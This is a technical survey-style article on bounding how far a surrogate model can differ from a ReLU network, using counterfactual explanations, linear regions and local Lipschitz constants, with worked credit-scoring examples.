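# How far a surrogate can differ from a piecewise-linear neural network: local Lipschitz bounds and covers of counterfactual inputs

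## Target models, surrogate models and counterfactual inputs

A surrogate model is trained to imitate another model, called the target. Whoever builds the surrogate often cannot inspect the target, so they fit the surrogate to a list of inputs and the target's outputs, perhaps with some explanation of each output. The two models may agree perfectly on the listed inputs and still differ by any amount at the inputs in between, unless there is a limit on how fast each model's output can change. Such limits always exist for neural networks built from piecewise-linear units, which are very common, but good ones can be hard to find.

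The usual example comes from consumer credit. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) describes an applicant who is refused a loan on an income of £30,000 a year and told that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. Suppose that £45,000 is the smallest income that would have done so. The applicant can then infer that the lender would also refuse the loan at £38,000, because that is below the minimum. A surrogate with the same outputs as the lender's model at £30,000 and £45,000 could still approve the loan at £38,000 if its output can rise and fall steeply enough within a few thousand pounds. Ruling this out requires a limit on how steeply the surrogate's output can change.

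### Probabilities, decisions and fidelity

The target model m takes an input x, a list of d numbers such as income, debt and years in work, and returns a probability m(x) between 0 and 1. The surrogate m̃ does the same. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (Dissanayake and Dutta, 2024) rescales every feature to between 0 and 1 and uses a threshold to turn the probability into a decision. An output of 0.5 or more is favourable (the loan is approved), and anything less is unfavourable. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the output is exactly 0.5. It is typically a line or curve when there are two features and a surface when there are three.

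In the networks considered here, layers of rectified linear units (ReLUs) compute a single score, the logit ℓ(x), and the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts it into a probability. Since σ(0) = 0.5, the boundary lies where the logit is zero. Each ReLU computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and returns max(0, z), which is z when z is positive and zero otherwise. The logit is therefore piecewise affine, with one affine function for each linear region of the input space.

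The standard measure of how well a surrogate imitates its target compares decisions only. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, define the fidelity of a surrogate as the share of inputs in a reference set D on which it gives the target's decision:

Fid(m̃) = (1/|D|) · Σ 1[m̃ and m give the same decision at x], with the sum over all x in D.

The bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it holds and 0 when it fails, so agreement on 188 of 200 applicants gives a fidelity of 0.94. Fidelity depends on the choice of D, sometimes heavily. For one way of training surrogates on census data, Dissanayake and Dutta measured an average fidelity of 91% on held-out records and 84% on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes various alternatives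 between agreement on a finite set of points and agreement everywhere.

Fidelity also differs from accuracy, because a faithful surrogate reproduces the target's answers even when they are wrong. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) bases its taxonomy on this distinction. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found surrogates that closely tracked a regression network but, in several cases, predicted worse than a plain linear model fitted to the data.

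### Counterfactual inputs

A counterfactual for an input x is an input w near x that the model classifies differently. Formally, w minimizes a chosen cost function for moving from x to w, among all inputs with the opposite decision. If the cost is the Euclidean distance ‖x − w‖, the result is the closest counterfactual.

For a refused applicant the closest counterfactual lies exactly on the decision boundary. The output changes continuously, so if m(w) were above 0.5, the straight path from x to w would already have reached 0.5 at some nearer input, and that input would have been the closer counterfactual. It also follows that every input nearer to x than w is gets the same decision as x. One counterfactual thus fixes the decision throughout a ball around the applicant, a good deal more than an ordinary labelled example provides. (For an approved applicant there is, strictly, no closest counterfactual,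 because refused inputs come as near to the boundary as one likes without reaching it. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, deal with this by counting the boundary as part of both regions.)

A linear model's decision boundary is a single hyperplane. Otto and colleagues prove that one closest counterfactual determines this whole boundary, and so the model's decisions, when the distance is smooth, such as straight-line distance. When the distance has corners, such as the sum of the absolute changes in each feature, their bound is one more query than the number of features. A ReLU network's boundary bends from one region to the next, so a closest counterfactual can determine at most the flat piece on which it lies. Determining the rest of the boundary requires other counterfactuals or some limit on the models.

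Counterfactuals in real use need not be the closest ones. Wachter and colleagues doubted that the smallest change is always the most helpful one to report, since some facts about people cannot change, and suggested offering several different counterfactuals. Providers also tend to supply counterfactuals only after unfavourable decisions, and such counterfactuals are called one-sided. A lender may tell a refused applicant how to get approved, but will rarely tell an approved applicant what would have led to a refusal. *RECAST* (Zhao, Krieger and colleagues, 2026) adds that this restriction serves to keep information about the model from leaking. A query about an approved applicant then returns a decision but no point near the boundary.

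### A limit on change and a cover of the boundary

A function f satisfies the Lipschitz inequality with constant γ over a set of inputs if

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ γ‖x − y‖

for every x and y in the set. With γ = 2, two inputs that lie 0.05 apart have outputs at most 0.1 apart. In a systematic review, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give the constants of the usual building blocks: 1 for the ReLU, and 1/4 for the sigmoid, where earlier literature had put 1. The correction is worth having, as it makes any bound on probabilities that passes through the sigmoid four times tighter. Two logits 0.4 apart, for instance, give probabilities at most 0.1 apart. The logits 0 and 0.4 come close to using up that allowance, with probabilities of 0.5 and about 0.599, because the sigmoid is steepest at the decision boundary.

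The local Lipschitz constant of a model is the largest ratio of output change to input change over a stated set of inputs. It can be far smaller than the constant that holds over all inputs. For example, the ReLU has a constant of 1 over all numbers but 0 over the negative numbers, where its output is always 0.

Limits on how fast the models' outputs change are useful only near inputs where the models agree, so the counterfactuals must also leave no large gaps along the decision boundary. A set of points is a δ-cover of the boundary if every point of the boundary lies within distance δ of at least one point in the set. On a straight boundary of length 1, points at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 form a 0.1-cover. Without the point at 0.5, the other four form only a 0.2-cover.

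### Who wants a guarantee

One way to explain a black-box model is to train a readable model, such as a small decision tree, to match it, and then read the tree. The explanation can be only as good as the match. Aïvodji and colleagues describe earlier work in which a dishonest producer of an unfair model could generate families of high-fidelity surrogates that were fairer than the model, and present these as its explanation. A high fidelity score therefore does not rule out a surrogate that makes the model look fairer than it is.

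Outside auditors also use surrogates. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model with only query access built surrogates of models that predict death or dependency. The surrogates' log-odds (here called the logit) differed from the originals' by 0.126 on average, compared with 0.186 for surrogates built by an analyst. Because the sigmoid has a Lipschitz constant of 1/4, the language model's surrogates differed from the originals by at most 0.032 in probability on average. That is close, but it is an average over test inputs, and the gap for a particular patient could be much larger.

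In the related problem of distillation, engineers train a small model, the student, to reproduce a large one, the teacher, so that the student can run where the teacher would be too slow or too expensive. In *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations*, Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) distilled a language model of 100 million parameters into one of 44 million and replaced half of the training texts with counterfactuals, which are lightly edited texts that change the teacher's prediction. With eight training texts in all, the student classified 75.8% of Amazon reviews correctly, compared with 67.1% for ordinary distillation. The higher accuracy makes it plausible that the student's decision boundary moved closer to the teacher's, but accuracy does not measure the distance between them.

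Students usually don't become exact copies of their teachers either. In the experiments of *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), agreement with the teacher's top choice was always below 100%. In *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, Wang (2026) objects more broadly to inferring from one matched score that the student has also acquired the teacher's calibration, robustness and behaviour in borderline cases.

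A close surrogate can disclose what the owner of a private model wants to keep secret. Aïvodji and colleagues showed that counterfactual explanations can reveal enough to build a high-fidelity copy, and Dissanayake and Dutta aimed to relate the number of explanations to the copy's error. European law requires explanations of automated decisions but also protects trade secrets. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a ruling on an Austrian customer who could not get a phone contract of €10 a month after an automated credit check. According to the court, it could be appropriate to tell such a person to what extent different data would have led to a different result, which is more or less a counterfactual. If a company invokes trade secrets, a court or supervisory authority has to balance the competing interests. To do that, it would need to know, among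 other things, how closely someone could reconstruct the model from a given set of counterfactuals.

### Outputs, decisions and the position of the boundary

A surrogate can be close to its target in several senses, and it is easy to prove one and then rely on another. A guarantee about outputs limits the output deviation |m̃(x) − m(x)|. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) measures this kind of closeness by the root-mean-square difference between two models' probabilities over 50,000 synthetic inputs around the case to be explained. A guarantee about decisions means that both outputs are on the same side of 0.5, at every input or at some share of them. A guarantee about position means that the two boundaries are near each other in the input space, whatever the outputs are elsewhere.

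Two models can make the same decisions but give very different outputs. If the surrogate's logit is ten times the target's, both logits are zero at the same inputs and have the same sign everywhere else, so the decisions always match. But where the target's logit is 0.5, its output is about 0.62 and the surrogate's is about 0.99.

The reverse happens where the outputs are nearly flat. For example, suppose a single feature x lies between 0 and 1, the target has logit 0.08(x − 0.3) and the surrogate has logit 0.08(x − 0.8). The logits differ by 0.04 throughout, so the probabilities never differ by more than 0.01. But the target approves applicants with x ≥ 0.3 and the surrogate only those with x ≥ 0.8, so the fidelity is one half if x is uniformly distributed.

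Matching a model's boundary is also different from matching its decisions. The model 1 − m has the same boundary as m but gives the opposite decision everywhere off it. In more realistic cases, two boundaries may lie very close together with most of the applicants in the gap, or far apart in a part of the input space with no applicants. Zhao and colleagues consider the second possibility decisive in their setting because, with few queries and one-sided counterfactuals, many classifiers with different boundaries fit everything an outsider has observed. They therefore aim for agreement in decisions and don't try to recover the boundary. This is reasonable for an auditor who cares about a known population, but less helpful to someone who wants to know what the surrogate does with unusual cases.

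A guarantee based only on inputs and outputs cannot extend to the weights inside the network. Jagielski and colleagues point out that multiplying the weights and bias going into a ReLU by any positive number, such as 2, and dividing the weights coming out by the same number leaves the function unchanged. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studies open language models as stand-ins for closed ones, reports that matching predictions do not imply matching attributions, so two models that agree in their outputs may respond to different parts of the input.

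There are four main ways to guarantee how closely a surrogate matches its target. The first is exact recovery of the target's affine pieces, which leaves no error to bound once all the pieces are known. The covering approach requires the surrogate and target to have equal outputs at counterfactuals that form a δ-cover. Their outputs on the target's boundary then differ by at most δ times the sum of the two local Lipschitz constants. The boundary-distance approach bounds the Hausdorff distance between the two models' boundaries, which is the greatest distance from a point on either boundary to the nearest point on the other. The verification approach bounds the difference between two networks directly from their known weights, without counterfactuals.

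## How a piecewise-linear network behaves within and across its linear regions

Inside one linear region, a ReLU network's logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, as in logistic regression. The weights change from region to region, so a surrogate that matches the target perfectly in one region may be quite inaccurate in the next. How much this matters depends on the number and size of the regions and how sharply the weights change between them.

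### Why the logit is affine inside a region

Consider a network with two hidden layers. The first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W₁, adds a vector of biases b₁ and applies a ReLU to each entry of the result. Each ReLU in effect multiplies its number by 1 or by 0. Loukas, Poiitis and Jegelka (2021), in *What training reveals about neural network complexity*, put these factors on the diagonal of a matrix S₁(x) whose other entries are zero. With a similar matrix S₂(x) for the second layer, the logit is

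ℓ(x) = W₃ S₂(x) (W₂ S₁(x) (W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

The ones and zeros in S₁(x) and S₂(x) make up the activation pattern of x, with a 1 for each active unit. The formula fails to be affine only because these two matrices depend on x. Among inputs with the same activation pattern they are constant, and multiplying out the brackets gives

ℓ(x) = a·x + c, with a = W₃S₂W₂S₁W₁ and c = W₃S₂W₂S₁b₁ + W₃S₂b₂ + b₃.

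The vector a is the region's slope, with one coefficient for each feature. Its length is the logit's local Lipschitz constant in that region. More hidden layers only add factors to the products.

The shape of a region follows from the same argument. A first-layer unit is active when its weighted sum is positive, which holds on one side of a hyperplane. Once we fix which first-layer units are active, the sums entering the second layer are also affine functions of x, so each second-layer unit adds another linear inequality. The inputs with a given pattern are therefore the solutions of a list of linear inequalities, one for each hidden unit. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) proves in this way that every region is a convex polytope, meaning that it has flat sides and contains the line segment between any two of its inputs.

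A network with N hidden units has 2^N conceivable patterns, but many of them cannot occur because no input satisfies the corresponding inequalities. Chu and colleagues counted 266 patterns in a network with two features and 22 hidden units, out of about four million conceivable ones.

*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes several non-equivalent definitions of a linear region. One alternative ignores activation patterns and takes the largest connected sets on which the function is affine. Such sets need not be convex. For example, the function max(0, min(x₁, x₂)), which a small ReLU network can compute, is zero on an L-shaped set. In practice, the difference between this definition and one based on activation patterns rarely matters. Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice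 Formulas*, compared the number of units that switch on or off along a segment with the number of kinks in the network's output. The two counts agreed in 159,094 of 159,100 measurements, and in the other six the kink was too slight for their test to detect.

### A target network with two regions

A very small target network shows all of this. It takes two features between 0 and 1, say an applicant's income x₁ and years in work x₂ after rescaling, and computes

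h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 0.5), h₂ = ReLU(x₂), ℓ = 4h₁ + 4h₂ − 2.

The second unit is active everywhere inside the unit square because x₂ is positive there. Only the first unit switches, so the square contains two linear regions.

| | x₁ < 0.5 | x₁ > 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Active units | h₂ | h₁ and h₂ |
| Logit | 4x₂ − 2 | 4x₁ + 4x₂ − 4 |
| Slope | (0, 4) | (4, 4) |
| Decision boundary | x₂ = 0.5 | x₁ + x₂ = 1 |

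On the border between the regions, where x₁ = 0.5, both formulas give 4x₂ − 2, so the logit is continuous, but the slope jumps by (4, 0), which is perpendicular to the border. The jump is perpendicular in any ReLU network because the two affine functions agree everywhere along the border, so their slopes can differ only in that direction. Özkan and Hirsch also give the size of the jump as the change in slope of the switching unit's own output multiplied by the effect of that output on the final score, which here is 1 × 4 = 4.

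A decision boundary bends wherever it crosses a border at which the slope jumps. Inside a region, the decision boundary is perpendicular to the slope, so it can cross a border without bending only if the slope keeps its direction. Since the jump is perpendicular to the border, the slope could keep its direction only if it were perpendicular to the border too. The decision boundary would then run parallel to the border and never cross it. In this example, the decision boundary runs horizontally from (0, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.5) and then descends at 45 degrees to the corner (1, 0). With more features, the straight pieces become the segments of hyperplanes that *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) describes. Regions that the decision boundary misses have the same decision throughout.

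The sigmoid makes the probability non-affine, even inside a single region. In the left-hand region, the logit is 0 at x₂ = 0.5, 1 at x₂ = 0.75 and 2 at x₂ = 1. The corresponding probabilities are 0.5, about 0.731 and about 0.881, so the first step adds 0.231 and the second only 0.150. The gradient of the probability is m(x)(1 − m(x))·a. Its direction is constant within a region, but its length falls from 1 at x₂ = 0.5 to about 0.42 at x₂ = 1. Interpolating linearly between the target's probabilities at a few points would therefore give the wrong answer, but this works for the logits, ln(m/(1 − m)), as long as the points share a region.

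### How many regions there are, and how much they differ

Real networks have far more than two linear regions, but far fewer than the maximum possible. Along a straight segment, each unit in the first layer can switch at most once, so n₁ units cut the segment into at most n₁ + 1 pieces. Each unit in the second layer can then switch at most once on each of these pieces, and the same applies to each later layer. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *Expressivity Saturation* that a ReLU network with L hidden layers therefore cuts the segment into at most (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)···(n_L + 1) pieces. For three hidden layers of 64 units, this bound is 274,625.

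Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, proved that when the weights and biases are random, as they are before training, the average number of regions along a line grows only in proportion to the number of hidden units. Exponentially many regions require finely tuned weights. For example, 3n + 4 units can produce a sawtooth with 2^n teeth, but a little noise in the weights removes most of them. Özkan and Hirsch have since given an explicit formula for the leading term of the average number of regions. For random networks with one input and three hidden layers of 64 units, the formula predicts 69.06 affine pieces between −1 and 1, and they measured 68.72 on average.

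Hanin and Rolnick's theorem is about random weights, so they also trained networks on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. During training, the number of regions along a line fell slightly and then recovered, staying within a small factor of the number of hidden units. They also measured the distance from an input to the nearest border, which they calculate as the minimum, over all hidden units, of |z(x)|/‖∇z(x)‖, where z is the weighted sum plus bias entering the unit. In the two-region example, the input (0.3, 0.7) gives 0.2/1 for the first unit and 0.7/1 for the second, so the nearest border is 0.2 away. In the trained networks, the average distance was roughly between 0.4 and 1.5 divided by the number of hidden units. With 192 units, that is between 0.002 and 0.008, so a counterfactual 0.1 away from an applicant may easily lie in a different region, where the applicant's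 own slope need not apply.

Still, crossing a border may change very little. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues, 2022) measures non-linearity along a segment by the area between the network's output and the straight line joining its values at the two ends. On the segment from (0, 0.5) to (1, 0.5) in the two-region example, the logit stays at 0 for the first half and then rises to 2, so the area is 0.5. If the weight on h₁ were 0.04 instead of 4, the segment would still cross two regions, but the area would be only 0.005.

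Gamba and colleagues found that this also happens in large networks. For two kinds of image classifier, they followed 1,024 closed paths through slightly shifted versions of training images. The rank correlation between the number of regions on a path and its non-linearity was between −0.15 and 0.27, so the count was a very poor measure of non-linearity. When they made one of the networks wider, the number of regions kept growing, but beyond a certain width the non-linearity fell because neighbouring regions had increasingly similar affine functions. A target with many regions may therefore be easy for a surrogate to approximate if most of the jumps in slope are small.

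Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, relate the density of borders to the slopes themselves. They add a little random noise to the biases, which shifts the borders, and compute the expected amount of border in a small ball around an input, divided by the volume of the ball. (The amount of border is a length when there are two features and an area when there are three.) Letting the ball shrink to a point gives a density at that input, and the average of this density over the data is the local complexity, LC. Their total variation, TV, is the average length of the network's slope over the same data. For the logit of the two-region example, with inputs spread uniformly over the square and no noise, it is (4 + 4√2)/2, or about 4.83. Rearranged, their theorem reads

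TV ≤ (C/(kL)) · (LC + correction terms),

where L is the number of layers, k depends on the noise, and C is the largest Lipschitz constant among the parts of the network that follow each hidden layer.

If there are few borders near the data, the average slope there must be small, provided that C is moderate and the correction terms are small. Patel and Montúfar caution that C changes during training and that the two quantities don't always move together. A bound on the average still allows very steep slopes where there is little data, and the decision boundary may well lie in such a region.

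### Where regions gather during training

There is some evidence that training moves region borders towards the decision boundary. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) trained a four-layer network of width 200 on 1,000 handwritten digits for 100,000 steps. They periodically estimated how many hidden units switch within a small neighbourhood of each data point. This number fell, rose and then fell again, with the last decline starting after about 10,000 steps. They also computed the exact regions on flat slices through the input space. On these slices, many borders collected around the decision boundary during the last decline, while the regions around the training points grew.

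Özkan and Hirsch found a related pattern in data with 30 features from images of breast tumours. They counted how many times hidden units switched along straight segments between patients, before and after training. In networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, training reduced the count by 24.1% on segments between two malignant cases and by 22.5% on segments between two benign ones, but raised it by 18.6% on segments between a malignant and a benign case. On segments between random points unrelated to the data, the count fell by only 4.3%. The changes between patients had the same direction in all 50 combinations of data split and starting weights. In a network with three hidden layers, the count between malignant and benign cases rose by 7.6% in the first layer and 30.5% in the third.

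A segment between a malignant and a benign case usually has to cross the decision boundary, so these results are consistent with those of Humayun and colleagues. But these results are weaker evidence about the boundary, because the additional switches could be anywhere along the segment. They also come from a single dataset.

If borders do gather near the decision boundary, it would be harder to bound a surrogate's error with counterfactuals, because the slope would change most often where the counterfactuals lie. Slopes measured at ordinary data points would be a poor guide to the slopes there. The boundary would also consist of many short flat pieces, so each closest counterfactual would determine less of it. Sampling does not reliably find these pieces. Wei, Qi and colleagues (2026) warn in *AffineLens* that it can systematically miss small regions near decision boundaries, and they instead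 use linear programming to enumerate every region in a bounded part of the input space. Enumeration requires the network's weights, so it is often possible only for the surrogate.

The pattern is not universal. Qi and colleagues trained small networks on points with random labels and made the task harder by adding points. The harder tasks left markedly fewer regions, even though the network had more detail to fit, and in the most difficult cases the decision boundary often deteriorated as well. The training objective also affects the number of regions. In *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization*, Wei, Qi and Shen (2026) added a penalty that draws borders towards the data early in training, and got more regions on their toy datasets. Examining a particular network is therefore safer than assuming that its regions are arranged in the usual way.

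### Reading a prediction from its region

Because the logit is exactly affine in each region, someone who has the weights can explain a prediction without approximation. Chu and colleagues' method for doing this, OpenBox, runs the input through the network, records the activation pattern, and multiplies out the matrices to get the region's slope and constant. The coefficients in the slope are the explanation, as in logistic regression. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (2024) treats such coefficients as an exact local interpretation that makes approximate methods unnecessary.

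LIME, one of those approximate methods, fits a simple model to the network's outputs around one input. Chu and colleagues compared it with OpenBox on two samples of 600 clothing images. OpenBox reproduced the network's probabilities exactly. LIME's predictions differed from them, greatly so on the harder sample, and some were below 0 or above 1.

The weakness of an exact reading is that it can change completely at a border. In the two-region example, applicants at (0.49, 0.4) and (0.51, 0.4) are almost identical, and their probabilities of approval are about 0.401 and 0.411. But the coefficients are (0, 4) for the first applicant and (4, 4) for the second, so income appears irrelevant for the first and as important as years in work for the second. OpenBox gave only about half of the images exactly the same explanation as their nearest neighbour. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*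 (2026), earlier researchers exploited these jumps by constructing tiny changes to an input that transform the explanation but hardly affect the prediction.

A feature with a coefficient of zero can still be important. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) makes this point about inputs for which a ReLU is inactive, since a small step may activate it. For the applicant at (0.49, 0.4), the coefficients are exact within the applicant's own region, but they show only one way to get approved, which is to raise x₂ by 0.1. Raising income alone by 0.11 would also work, and the closest counterfactual, (0.545, 0.455), is only about 0.078 away, on the other side of the border.

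Chu and colleagues partly address this problem by also reporting the inequalities that place an input in its region. For this applicant, the relevant inequality is x₁ ≤ 0.5, which at least shows that something changes at an income of 0.5. Another option is to check how far from the input the explanation holds. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019) gives algorithms that find a neighbourhood of the input where the slope is provably stable.

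A slight error in the position of a border can also make a surrogate's explanations wrong. Suppose a surrogate copies the two-region network but has its border at x₁ = 0.52 instead of 0.50. The logits then differ by at most 0.08 and the probabilities by at most 0.02, which most people would consider an excellent match. But for incomes between 0.50 and 0.52, the target's coefficients are (4, 4) and the surrogate's are (0, 4). An auditor who relied on the surrogate would tell these applicants that a small rise in income makes no difference, when for the target it counts as much as an equal rise in years in work.

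## Local Lipschitz constants and what it takes to compute them

The slope in a linear region limits how fast the logit changes inside that region. Bounding a surrogate's error requires a similar limit over a larger set of inputs, which may contain many regions. The local Lipschitz constant provides this limit, and for a piecewise-linear network it usually equals the length of the steepest slope in the set. Finding that slope can take hours even for a small network with known weights, and it may be impossible if the network can only be queried.

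### A constant needs a named set

A function is locally Lipschitz if every input has a neighbourhood on which the Lipschitz inequality holds with some constant. Both the neighbourhood and the constant may vary between inputs. For example, 1/x is locally Lipschitz on the numbers between 0 and 1, but no single constant works for all of them because the slope of 1/x is unbounded near 0. Splittgerber (2026), in *ExLipBaB*, warns against confusing this property with the local Lipschitz constant, a number defined for a particular set of inputs. Only the constant can be used in an error bound. Every ReLU network is locally Lipschitz, so the property doesn't help to distinguish a good surrogate from a bad one.

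Papers define the local Lipschitz constant differently. The usual definition is the largest ratio of output change to input distance over all pairs of inputs in the set. Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, consider only pairs that include one fixed nominal input. Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, also fix an input, but their constant is the largest change in output within a given distance of it, without dividing by the distance. For a single ReLU with nominal input −1 and all inputs from −5 to 3, the constant is 1 over all pairs, 3/4 relative to the nominal input, and 3 by the definition of Ebihara and colleagues. Anyone using a constant from one paper in a formula from another should therefore check that the definitions match. Here, the constant is always the one over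 all pairs.

Enlarging the set can never reduce the constant, since every pair of inputs in the smaller set is also in the larger one. The global constant, taken over all inputs, is therefore an upper bound for any local one.

### The steepest slope

On a convex set, the Lipschitz constant of a piecewise-linear function is the largest slope length among the regions that the set overlaps. For any two inputs x and y in the set, the segment between them stays inside the set, and region borders cut it into finitely many pieces. On a piece of length t in a region with slope a, the logit changes by at most ‖a‖t. The total change is therefore at most the largest slope length times ‖x − y‖, so the constant cannot be greater than the largest slope length. It cannot be smaller either, because when two nearby inputs in the steepest region differ in the direction of the slope, the logit changes by exactly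 the largest slope length times the distance between them.

In the two-region example, the slopes are (0, 4) and (4, 4), with lengths 4 and √32, or about 5.66. So the logit's constant is 4 on the left half of the square, and about 5.66 on the right half and on the square as a whole. The segment from (0.3, 0.4) to (0.7, 0.8) crosses the border at its midpoint. The logit rises by 0.8 on the first half of the segment and 1.6 on the second, 2.4 in total. The constant for the whole square allows a rise of up to 3.2 over that distance.

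Since the slope of the sigmoid is at most 1/4, the constants for the probability are at most 1 on the left and 1.41 on the right. Both bounds are exact because the decision boundary, where the sigmoid is steepest, runs through both regions. The constant is smaller away from the boundary, for example 0.79 for inputs on the left with x₂ ≥ 0.75. Closest counterfactuals lie on the boundary, so these smaller constants don't apply around them.

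*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) states the largest-slope theorem for any open set, but its proof follows the segment from x to y and so requires the set to be convex. The theorem can fail on a non-convex set. For example, the function ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 2) is 0 up to x = 1, rises to 1 at x = 2 and stays there. On the union of (0, 1) and (2, 3), its slope is 0 everywhere, but its Lipschitz constant is 1 because the output rises by 1 across a gap of length 1.

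This matters in practice because the inputs near a bent decision boundary don't form a convex set. One can instead compute the constant over a convex set that contains them, such as the whole square, or compute a separate constant for a ball around each counterfactual.

### Why cheap estimates mislead

The easiest upper bound to compute is the product of the norms of the weight matrices. The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and a ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so the whole network can't increase that distance by more than a factor of this product. For the two-region network the product is 1 × 5.66, which happens to be exact for the square. The bound is also 5.66 for the left half, where the true constant is 4, because the norms don't depend on which units are active.

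Norm products can also miss cancellation. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) always returns 0, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. Its first layer has weights 1 and 1, and its output layer has weights 1 and −1, so each layer has norm √2 and the product is 2. Subtracting an exact copy of a network from the original causes the same problem, so norm products are a poor way to bound the difference between two networks.

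The excess tends to grow with depth, since the layers' norms multiply. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) examined a 30-layer network whose norm product was about 31 billion. The gradient at the centre of their input set had length 0.0015. The gradient at one input gives only a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant, so this doesn't prove that the product was trillions of times too large. But their certified upper bounds for small balls around that input were close to the gradient's length.

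The norm product also overestimates the Lipschitz constant of shallow networks. Splittgerber trained 20 small ReLU networks on the absolute value function, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. Their exact constants averaged 1.15, and their norm products averaged 3.12. Keeping the norm product small during training guarantees a small constant but limits what the network can learn. Splittgerber cites a result that a ReLU network cannot learn the absolute value function if its norm product has to stay below 2.

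A different shortcut is to compute the gradient at many inputs and take the length of the longest one. This normally gives a lower bound, because other regions may be steeper. If the steepest region fills a thousandth of the set, 100 uniformly random inputs will miss it about 90% of the time. A large sample may not help much when there are many features. For a network with 11 features trained on wine-quality data, Splittgerber evaluated the gradient on a grid of five million points and got a lower bound of 1.629, while the exact global constant was 4.23. In 11 dimensions, a grid of that size has only about four values per feature.

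Computed gradients can be wrong at region borders. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. But software such as PyTorch takes the derivative of a ReLU at 0 to be 0, so it reports a slope of 0 at x = 0. Jordan and Dimakis give an example where the reported slope is too high. The function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) also equals x, but PyTorch reports a slope of 2 at x = 0, so a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant based on that gradient would be invalid.

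These errors occur when two units switch at the same input in a way that a slight change in the weights would undo. Jordan and Dimakis prove that they cannot happen if the network is in general position, as it is for almost all choices of weights. This means roughly that the borders where different units switch meet only as generic surfaces would (in two dimensions, at isolated points, and never three at once). The reported gradient is then always the gradient of an adjacent region or a weighted average of such gradients, so its norm never exceeds the largest of theirs. Missing a steep region is a far more serious risk when sampling gradients.

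### How hard the exact problem is

Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard for Euclidean distance, so probably no algorithm is fast for every network. Jordan and Dimakis proved that even approximating the constant well is hard in the worst case when distance is measured by the largest change in any one feature or by the sum of the absolute changes in all features. Their result assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. If it holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of d^(1−c) of the true constant, for any constant c > 0, where d is the size of the network's description. When c is small, this factor is very large for large networks.

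Their proof turns a graph into a network. An independent set is a set of vertices no two of which are joined by an edge, and finding the size of the largest one in a graph is known to be hard. The network has one input for each vertex, which its first layer limits to the range from −1 to 1. It also has one later unit for each vertex, which is active only if that vertex's input is close to 1 and the inputs of all its neighbours are close to −1. Two neighbouring vertices therefore cannot both have active units, so the active units always correspond to an independent set. Each active unit can add exactly 1 to the sum of the absolute values of the slope's coefficients, because of how the output weights are chosen, so the largest possible sum is the size of the largest independent set. For three vertices in a row, it is 2, with the units of the two end vertices active. A fast method for approximating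 the constants of all ReLU networks would therefore also quickly approximate the size of the largest independent set.

This is a statement about the worst case. Trained networks may be much easier, and exact methods do succeed on small ones.

### Methods and what they certify

Some methods give an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant, some give a lower bound, and some give neither. Only an upper bound can guarantee that a surrogate is close to its target. Jordan and Dimakis compared several methods with LipMIP, their exact method, on networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s and on networks trained on synthetic data with ten features.

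| Method | What it provides | Average error, digits | Average error, synthetic data | Average time, digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest sampled gradient | Lower bound | −42% | −33% | 0.33 s |
| CLEVER (statistical extrapolation from samples) | Estimate without a guarantee | −37% | +28% | 21 s |
| LipMIP | Exact constant | 0% | 0% | 69 s |
| LipMIP relaxed to a linear program | Upper bound | +39% | +362% | 0.23 s |
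| LipSDP (semidefinite relaxation) | Upper bound | +114% | +39% | 21 s |
| Norm product | Upper bound | +213% | +997% | under 0.001 s |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to LipSDP, which bounds the global constant for Euclidean distance. LipMIP computes local constants for the other two distances, the largest change in any one feature and the sum of the changes. The constant depends on which distance is used. For the slope (4, 4), it is 5.66 for Euclidean distance, 8 for the largest change and 4 for the sum.

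LipMIP expresses the network and the calculation of its gradient as linear inequalities, with a variable for each ReLU that is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if not. A standard solver then searches for the longest gradient. Stopping the search early still gives a valid upper bound.

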